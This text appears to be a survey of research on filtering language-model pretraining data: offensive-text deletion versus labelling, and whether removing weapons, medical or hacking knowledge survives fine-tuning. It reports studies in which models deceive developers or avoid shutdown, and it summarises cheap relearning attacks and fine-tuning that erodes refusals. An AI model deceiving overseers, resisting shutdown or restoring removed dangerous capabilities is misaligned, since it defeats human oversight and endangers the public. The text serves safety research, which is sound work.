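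The first condition clearly covers a filter that hides a massacre. It is less helpful for hate speech, because people who invoke the same human rights disagree about which limits on speech those rights allow. The second condition could cover a lot of ordinary filtering. A company that removes sexual content to protect its brand is acting in its own interest, and its users usually can't see or challenge the decision. Whether this counts as misuse depends on how much the users lose, which the condition does not specify.

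The best reply is that censors don't need these tools. Ball and Hackemann themselves mention that a government can ban foreign models, as China has done. Word lists and blocked websites are also much older than language models. This is convincing for simple filters, but less so for classifiers that can recognise a viewpoint however someone words it. Safety researchers are making these classifiers better and easier to use, and a censor can adopt the improvements.

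Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue, because models without safeguards could help criminals and have already contributed to suicides. They recommend independent audits, tests that detect missing information, and competition between many models. Audits would do little against a government that orders the censorship, but a competing model trained on other data could contain the information that the censored one lacks.

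### Four ways to settle the definition

The narrowest policy is to delete only what is illegal or condemned almost everywhere, such as images of child abuse. Developers could leave the rest to post-training, as Meta appears to have done with Llama 2. But this policy leaves most abuse in the data. Davani and colleagues found the most disagreement over comments about religion, gender and sexual orientation. Abuse often targets people for these traits, but a rule that requires wide agreement would protect them from it least, and they seldom decide what stays in the data.

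Following local law has the advantage that someone other than the company makes the rules, usually in public. In a democracy, voters can change them and courts can review them. But the law can require censorship, as the Chinese standard does. Laws also conflict. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, and a company normally pretrains one model for both countries. It could pay for a second training run or apply the strictest law to everyone. Ball and Hackemann expect companies to be tempted by the second option because it is cheaper, which would let the strictest government decide for users elsewhere.

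A third option is to let the affected communities decide. BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteer researchers, tried something like this with ROOTS, the corpus it built for its language model BLOOM. Volunteers proposed sources in dozens of languages, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for text in their language from a general web crawl. Someone who knows a language is more likely to recognise a local insult, or to see that a word on a blocklist is harmless.

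Some evidence suggests that communities would make different choices from outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States judged 6,822 short texts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each text. They disagreed on 27.5 percent of the texts, and when they did, the outsiders were more often the ones who called the text toxic. Texts about Asian people were an exception, with outsiders more often missing harm that Asian annotators saw. Letting communities decide might therefore keep more text in the training data than letting outsiders decide.

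Part of the 27.5 percent must be ordinary disagreement between small panels, which reached about 19 percent in Lee and colleagues' random groups of five. The texts were also machine-written, and people might judge real posts differently. But existing moderation tools matched the group members' labels only 63.6 percent of the time on average. A program that called every text harmless would have been right about 60 percent of the time, since about 40 percent of the texts were toxic.

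The most serious problem with this approach is that members of a community disagree with each other. In the study of reclaimed slurs described earlier, annotators hardly agreed about slurs against their own group, and Chance and colleagues conclude that dividing people into insiders and outsiders is too simple. Someone still has to choose who speaks for a community, and people who volunteer may be unlike those who don't, as in the example of the gay man and the two annotators.

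Developers can avoid part of the decision by labelling contested content instead of deleting it, as LAION did with its pictures. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on who is judging. A company that uses Qwen3Guard can treat controversial text as safe in one product and unsafe in another.

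The middle category, "sensitive", is hard to apply consistently. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, annotators agreed well on what was safe or harmful but much less on what was sensitive. This is partly because "sensitive" also covered cases where no label had a majority. In those cases, the label shows that people disagreed but not who objected or why, which a user would need to know to choose a sensible threshold.

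Language models could help find contested texts, but they aren't yet good at it. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to tell items that only one cultural group considered unsafe from items that every group considered safe. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.72, but flagging every item would have scored 0.67, since half were contested. The team also tested two small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, and neither reliably predicted each group's verdict. Larger models may do better, but until someone tests them, developers will need people from each culture to label the examples.

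Labelling seems the best default for content outside the narrow category that almost everyone condemns. A developer can change a label or a threshold before the next training run, whereas nobody can recover a deleted text from a published corpus. However, labelling gives the choice only to people who can afford to train a model. Someone in Singapore who uses an American chatbot can't set the threshold for its training data and may not know what the threshold was.

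## How does a model's behaviour change when offensive text is removed, kept or rewritten?

Labelling offensive text instead of deleting it makes sense only if a model can learn from the text without imitating it. Researchers have tested this by training models on different versions of the same data. Deletion made models less likely to write offensive text but worse at recognising it. Models trained on only the safest text were also more likely to help with harmful requests. Labelling or rewriting the text often worked better than deleting it, but the models that researchers trained from scratch were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

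### Deleting toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models and ran most of their experiments on models with 1.5 billion parameters. For several models, they took C4 before word-list filtering, scored its documents with Perspective API, and deleted those that scored above a toxicity threshold. For another, they deleted the least toxic documents instead.

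To measure toxic output, they had each model continue a set of prompts many times and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure recognition of toxic text, they fine-tuned each model on labelled posts and tested how well it separated toxic posts from harmless ones. The table shows the average change relative to unfiltered C4.

| Version of C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
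|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents deleted | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. Recognition of toxic text fell much more on posts designed to fool classifiers than on the other test sets. A threshold of 0.5 achieved two thirds of the reduction in toxic output with about a third of the loss in recognition, so a moderate filter may be the better choice.

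Perspective both selected the text for deletion and scored the model's output. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model avoiding whatever Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless sentences in African American English.

The strictest filter also lowered scores on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7 percent. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller corpus may explain this, but a quality filter that deleted more than half of C4 raised the same scores by 0.7 percent. It also increased toxic output by 9.6 percent, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters can leave a higher share of harmful text. Longpre and colleagues advised that, during pretraining, developers preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity, and pointed to later methods for reducing toxic output.

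### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so no clean text was displaced.

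They expected the toxic text to make toxicity easier to suppress later. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers describe. The model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions lie close together. Li and colleagues measure this entanglement for a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

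E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is an arrow of length 1, so the overlap between two arrows depends only on the angle between them. If the direction for toxicity is 20 degrees from the direction for informal speech, their overlap is cos 20° = 0.94, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.94 units away from informal speech. At 60 degrees, the side effect is 0.5 units.

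Li and colleagues proposed that a concept gets a more distinct direction in a model when it appears more often in the training data. They tested this in a tiny artificial model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. As they added examples of the rarest patterns, the directions for those patterns overlapped less with the others. The evidence from language models was weaker. Simple classifiers trained to detect toxicity from the models' internal activations were only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, when the training data included 25 percent 4chan text. However, more parts of that model represented toxicity very clearly, and those are the parts that matter for suppressing it.

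The team suppressed toxicity with a method called steering. They picked the 30 parts of each model that represented toxicity most clearly and shifted the values of those parts away from it while the model wrote. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and perplexity on ordinary text, which is calculated from the paper's loss figures. Lower is better for both.

| Training data | Steering | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
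|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text produced more toxic output than the clean model, which was trained without it. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model on both Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, with little increase in perplexity. The advantage was less clear with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar perplexity, and in that comparison the 4chan model was less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

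The result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common kind of post-training that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, matters more to most developers. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 27.5 and 13.0 for the model trained on data with 10 percent 4chan text. The two models had almost the same perplexity. When the models were instead fine-tuned on good example answers, the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points.

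Li and colleagues got the best steering results when 10 percent of the training data was toxic, but they warn that developers would have to find the best percentage for their own models. It is unclear whether the share of toxic text matters or the total amount. Ten percent was about 2 billion tokens in this experiment. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens that was only 0.1 percent toxic would contain 10 billion toxic tokens, so if the amount matters, a large corpus may contain enough even after filtering. A larger model also has more dimensions, which might reduce the overlap between concepts without extra toxic text. The experiment is a good reason to test models after post-training before concluding that cleaner data is safer, but it does not justify making 4chan posts a tenth of a corpus.

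### Marking sentences as good or bad

Toxic text can also stay in the data with a label. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put one of two markers, called control tokens, before every sentence in the training data, depending on whether a toxicity classifier had rated the sentence acceptable. The model learned what kind of text follows each marker. When the researchers used the finished model, they put the marker for acceptable text first.

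Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why this helps. A model without labels has to infer from the context what kind of text it is reading:

p(next word | context) = Σ p(next word | context, label) × p(label | context)

Without a label, the model's probability for the next word is an average over the possible labels, weighted by how likely each label is in that context. Suppose an insult has a 10 percent chance of coming next in a toxic passage and a 0.1 percent chance in an acceptable one. If the context makes both kinds of passage equally likely, the insult's overall chance is about 5 percent. If the model is given the label "good", which marks acceptable text, the chance is 0.1 percent.

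Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with deletion, reweighting and ordinary training. Their models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For each method, they generated 4,096 texts and calculated the average probability of toxicity. Labelling reduced it the most, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, followed by deletion. Compared with ordinary training, labelling also made the model slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, while the other methods made it worse. The two reweighting methods lowered toxicity only slightly and made the models noticeably worse at general language tasks. As in Longpre and colleagues' study, the same classifier scored the training data and the output.

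The team then had another model write prompts to provoke toxic replies, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. Replies from the model trained with labels stayed much less toxic than the ordinary model's, but they kept getting more toxic as the rounds went on. Introducing the labels only in the last half or the last tenth of training worked less well than using them from the start.

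Li and colleagues got less consistent results from labels. When they labelled each training sentence as toxic or non-toxic in plain English, the Toxigen score fell from 41.4 to 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score fell only from 31.2 to 30.1.

Castillo and colleagues replaced the two markers with 844 labels for features of the text, and trained a model with three billion parameters. The labels enter through a separate channel that the user's text can't alter. Hostile prompts were less effective against this model than against comparable open models. A smaller version also did better than a conventional model of the same size that the team trained the same way. These results suggest that labels can work in larger models, but the team didn't compare labelling toxic text with deleting it.

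### Rewriting, refusals and labels together

Maini and colleagues measured whether a model helps with harmful requests, which is a different kind of harm from toxicity. A model can explain how to commit fraud without using offensive words, so low toxicity doesn't guarantee a low score on this test.

Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. All of them went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards they almost never complied with harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with after this fine-tuning. The second row of the table replaces the first, and each later row adds something to the row above it.

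| Pretraining data | Attack success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | – |
| Only the safest text (harm score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same pages | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| Plus harm markers and a search that drops risky drafts | 8.4% | −11.6 points |

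Strict deletion alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model wasn't trained on harmful material and so didn't learn how to respond to it. Their filter kept only pages with the lowest possible harm score, so a filter that deleted just the worst pages might not have the same effect.

Rewriting produced the largest improvement of any change to the text itself. The paper credits moral lessons with the largest gain, but adding them produced the smallest improvement in the table. Refusals might have helped more if the team had added them before the rewritten pages.

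The last step combines two changes, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the markers and how much from the search. When the team added the markers only after ordinary pretraining, attacks succeeded about 30 percent of the time. This doesn't isolate the effect of adding markers early either, because the comparison model also seems to have lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons.

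In a follow-up with models of the same size and mostly the same data, Sam and colleagues varied when these interventions began. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. Training on only safe text again produced the least safe model immediately after pretraining. That model also answered 6.0 percent of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained with rewritten text and the other interventions from the start.

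The best time to start the interventions depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, models tested right after pretraining were safest if the interventions had begun 20 or 60 percent of the way through. With the search that drops risky drafts, starting immediately worked best. Earlier interventions also made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in the model's internal numbers, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' explanation.

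Rewriting depends on a language model that can do it well. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently capable general model can remove toxicity from text without special training. But in *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o mini refused to rephrase some toxic sentences, even after a second, more detailed prompt. Some passages, such as insults that express only contempt for a group, have no harmless equivalent, and the paper notes that some toxic texts lose their meaning when rephrased.

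Later training can also reduce the benefit of safer pretraining data. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on only safe pictures, this made every one produce more unsafe output, including those pretrained on filtered data. For language models, safety text near the end of pretraining may offer some protection. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO weakened a model's performance on a test of refusing unsafe prompts by 51.2 percentage points when pretraining had ended with ordinary web text, compared with 35.7 points when it had ended with safety text.

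### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

*Alignment Pretraining* directly compares removing text about misbehaving AI with adding examples of good behaviour. Text about misbehaving AI is seldom offensive, but a model might imitate it just as it might imitate offensive text. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

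One version of the model was trained on unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist removed about 9 percent of the documents, and with them most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. These documents covered situations like those in only one of the two sets of test questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

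| Pretraining data | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Deleting bad examples of AI behaviour helped, but adding good ones helped far more, even on questions that the new documents didn't cover. Doing both worked about as well as only adding good examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to deletion, because the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI. The good examples also often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so they taught the model about the choices in the test.

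The advantage persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with added good examples. The model with added bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, much as Li and colleagues' 4chan models responded better to DPO. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, while deletion lowered them by about 1 point.

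The researchers trained each version only once, and each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip. Adding documents later takes much less computing time. When they added good examples only in the final 1 percent of training before post-training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples were included throughout. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) applies the late approach to larger models, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Such experiments can test the effect of adding text but not of deleting it, because the models have already trained on the web.

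### When to delete, label or rewrite

None of these experiments compared all three methods on the same model with the same tests, so the choice depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Deletion is a reasonable choice for a model that should seldom produce abuse and that people will use without much post-training. It also has an advantage in open-weight models, because anyone who runs a model trained on labelled text can start a prompt with the "bad" marker to ask for the text the developer wanted to avoid.

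Labelling looks better than deletion if the developer controls how the model runs. The model can still learn to recognise abuse, which a moderation tool needs to do. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment with small models, labelling also led to less toxic text than deletion did. Reweighting had too little effect in that experiment to be a good substitute.

For a chatbot that will receive harmful requests, the best-supported approach is to rewrite harmful pages and add examples of refusals. The evidence comes mainly from one group's models with 1.7 billion parameters, and it is stronger against strict deletion than against removing only the worst pages. Rewriting is a poor choice for historical sources and news reports because a changed detail can make them false, so keeping the original with a label would be safer.

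## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Filtering can make a model much worse at a dangerous subject while leaving most of its other abilities intact. But it doesn't keep the knowledge out permanently, because anyone with suitable text can train the finished model on the subject, often for less than $100.

A developer who filters out instructions for a weapon wants the model not to have the information at all. This differs from the aim of filtering out abuse, which a model still has to recognise. Success in keeping dangerous knowledge out depends on whether the model can work out the missing facts from the rest of its training data, and on how hard it is for someone to put them back.

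*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that facts may be easier to filter out than behaviour because a technical fact is precise and a model learns it from a small number of documents. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. This is speculation, but it would explain why Maini and colleagues' models became more compliant after training on only the safest text, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models became less knowledgeable.

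### Anthropic's test with weapons information

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tried six ways of scoring documents in order to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation counted names from a list of suspicious terms. Another flagged a document if a language model specialised in harmful text predicted it much better than an ordinary one did. The method that needed the most computation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to judge each document against written rules.

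The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it used Claude to write harmful and harmless ones. Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96 on them, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model.

It also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet. The second check made the filter useless, although the earlier arithmetic on rare content suggests it should help. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects this happened because real web pages differ from the machine-written documents in its test. If so, a high F1 score on such documents is a poor guide to how well a filter will work.

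For the main experiment, the team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on the same number of filtered documents. It tested them with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a safer stand-in for weapons knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction, because each question has four options and guessing would give 25 percent:

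Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing

Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing

Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If we assume that a model has either learned an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model had learned about 12 answers in 100 (8.7 / 75) and the filtered one about 8. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's knowledge, though there was little to begin with. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be several percentage points above or below a third.

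The filtered model did not do significantly worse on the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, general knowledge, and chemistry and biology. The maths results were too noisy to show much. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues did test this, on models with 6.9 billion parameters that each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter targets biology that is related to biological weapons, and it has two stages:

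1. A program searches each document for key terms, which a language model had picked out of 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. This settles about 92 percent of documents.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold. A leaflet about covering one's mouth when coughing might contain listed terms, but the classifier should keep it.

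The classifier runs on only about one document in twelve, so it adds 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

The team mostly used the first stage, the word list, alone. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, they removed every document it flagged, 8.4 percent of the total, from the data for all filtered models. The classifier made a difference only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text. In that phase, the "strong" filter again removed every document the word list flagged (9.4 percent), while the "weak" filter used the classifier to restore almost half of them. The results are therefore mainly evidence about filtering with a broad word list, which removes a lot of harmless biology.

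The team tested the models on WMDP's biology questions in two forms. When the models had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. The filtered models showed no overall loss of ability outside biology.

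The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, in up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this attack better than any of the alternatives. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

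In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that 10,000 training steps are not many and that someone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. It predicts that attackers will have more trouble finding good text, since creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

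Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from doing so, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A model with a search tool can find this kind of text itself, so filtering such a model's training data mainly protects information that is hard to find online.

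### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology, the closest subject, intact.

The token filter has to take context into account, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. To label examples, the researchers used a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter can learn to remove the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

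For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford express the loss as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, filtering slowed learning of medical text more than 7,000-fold when it replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, and about 30-fold when it removed whole documents. If the token-filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, a model trained on unfiltered data could have matched it on medical text after one hour.

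The slowdown is so large partly because a model's error falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. With a slowdown of 7,000, the filtered model's error on medical text is then about 1.56 times (7,000^0.05) that of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. With a slowdown of 30, it is about 1.19 times as high.

These differences still clearly affected what the models could do. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models also answered common health questions correctly far less often, and one answer listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

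Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model. The 7,000-fold slowdown does not show how hard this relearning is. They compared filtering with RMU, a post-training method for making a model forget a subject. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

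Filtering also didn't stop the models from learning to refuse. After refusal training, the model with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few others, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily learn to refuse subjects whose vocabulary it has hardly seen. Toxic text is different because it often consists of familiar words.

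Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses.

### Relearning for about 80 dollars

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic that filtering can prevent relearning. Protein language models train on amino acid sequences much as language models train on text. Biologists use these protein models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of open biological models already leave out some viral data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

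The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

Then the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences it had removed. At the largest model size, recovering the ability to predict viral sequences took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations). That takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the ability to predict mutations cost about $23 at most.

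The largest filtered model regained some of its lost ability from related data, without seeing the removed sequences. Fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model in mutation predictions for viral proteins, and 33 percent on a separate set of viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead.

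Scale AI, which studied filtered biological models with Princeton University and others, also reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. But models do not always learn the removed knowledge from the data that remains. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models became worse at predicting those families' proteins and stayed about as good at the rest.

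### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree more about what counts as durable than about the results. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with post-training safeguards, which fail much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues consider the cost of an attack. They estimate that one full fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* took about ten hours on a high-end chip and cost 50 dollars, and conclude that someone with the right text could undo that filtering for less than 100 dollars.

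Measured against the original training, the protein filter even held up better. Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the largest protein model needed:

6 × 3 billion parameters × 315 billion tokens ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs

The 24 exaFLOPs used for recovery are about 0.4 percent of that. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion used in the original training.

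The more important difference is how easy the data is to get. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably leave out the cost of finding them. Someone who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to find texts and recognise which are accurate, and a person with the expertise to do that has less need of the model. The price of computing is therefore a good estimate of the total cost for proteins, but probably far too low for weapons knowledge.

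The tests also differ. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers and measured how well the models predicted other medical papers. A model can improve on this test by learning the style and vocabulary of such papers before it learns much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific documents but tested with questions, which is a harder test of whether the model has relearned the facts.

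It is unclear how much training much larger models would need to relearn filtered knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less data to recover, relative to the amount they had trained on, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. One possible reason for the difference is that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

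### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder by using the removed text instead of throwing it away. They again used medicine as the stand-in. An ordinary training step changes the model's parameters θ so that it predicts the remaining text better. After every fifty such steps, their method adds a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. In simplified form:

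ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the error on the remaining text

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × gradient of the error on the removed text

Here, η sets the step size and c sets the suppression strength. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error and adding it raises the error.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

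| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The largest model needed 20 times as much text with suppression as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But the 2.09 million tokens it needed with suppression are only about sixteen novels' worth of text, which an attacker could easily collect and train on. The document-filtered model needed less than one novel, so little that it was probably adjusting to the style of medical papers more than learning medicine.

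Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions, which depend less on style. On these, the model with suppression scored lower than the document-filtered one throughout a longer attack, but by the end it scored about the same as the token-filtered model, so its advantage over token filtering did not last. Combining suppression with token filtering might work better, but they have not tried it.

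Suppression also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If an ordinary filter wrongly flags a biology paper, the model doesn't see it, whereas suppression may train the model to predict that paper badly. The largest suppressed model did somewhat worse on biology questions than the document-filtered one, though better than the token-filtered one.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried removing dangerous material from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released in October 2026 with open weights and about three trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of the model's ability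 to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Without them, it would have overtaken DeepSeek's model, so on this test Moonshot achieved its stated aim. But the cuts removed only a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

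General programming skill probably explains most of the remaining hacking ability. Finding a flaw to exploit it requires much the same understanding of code as finding it to fix it. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that Moonshot tried to preserve general coding skills. A model can learn most of what hacking requires from ordinary programming, whereas a fact about a particular pathogen may appear in only a few documents.

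The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining filtering. Baptista reports that Moonshot removed material from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments, which are exercises that reward a model for succeeding. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's size that it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the base model had already learned from any hacking material in Kimi K3's pretraining data, and the cuts could only limit what it learned afterwards. Removing the material before pretraining might have had a larger effect.

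Moonshot had good reason not to rely on refusals. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

### What legitimate users lose

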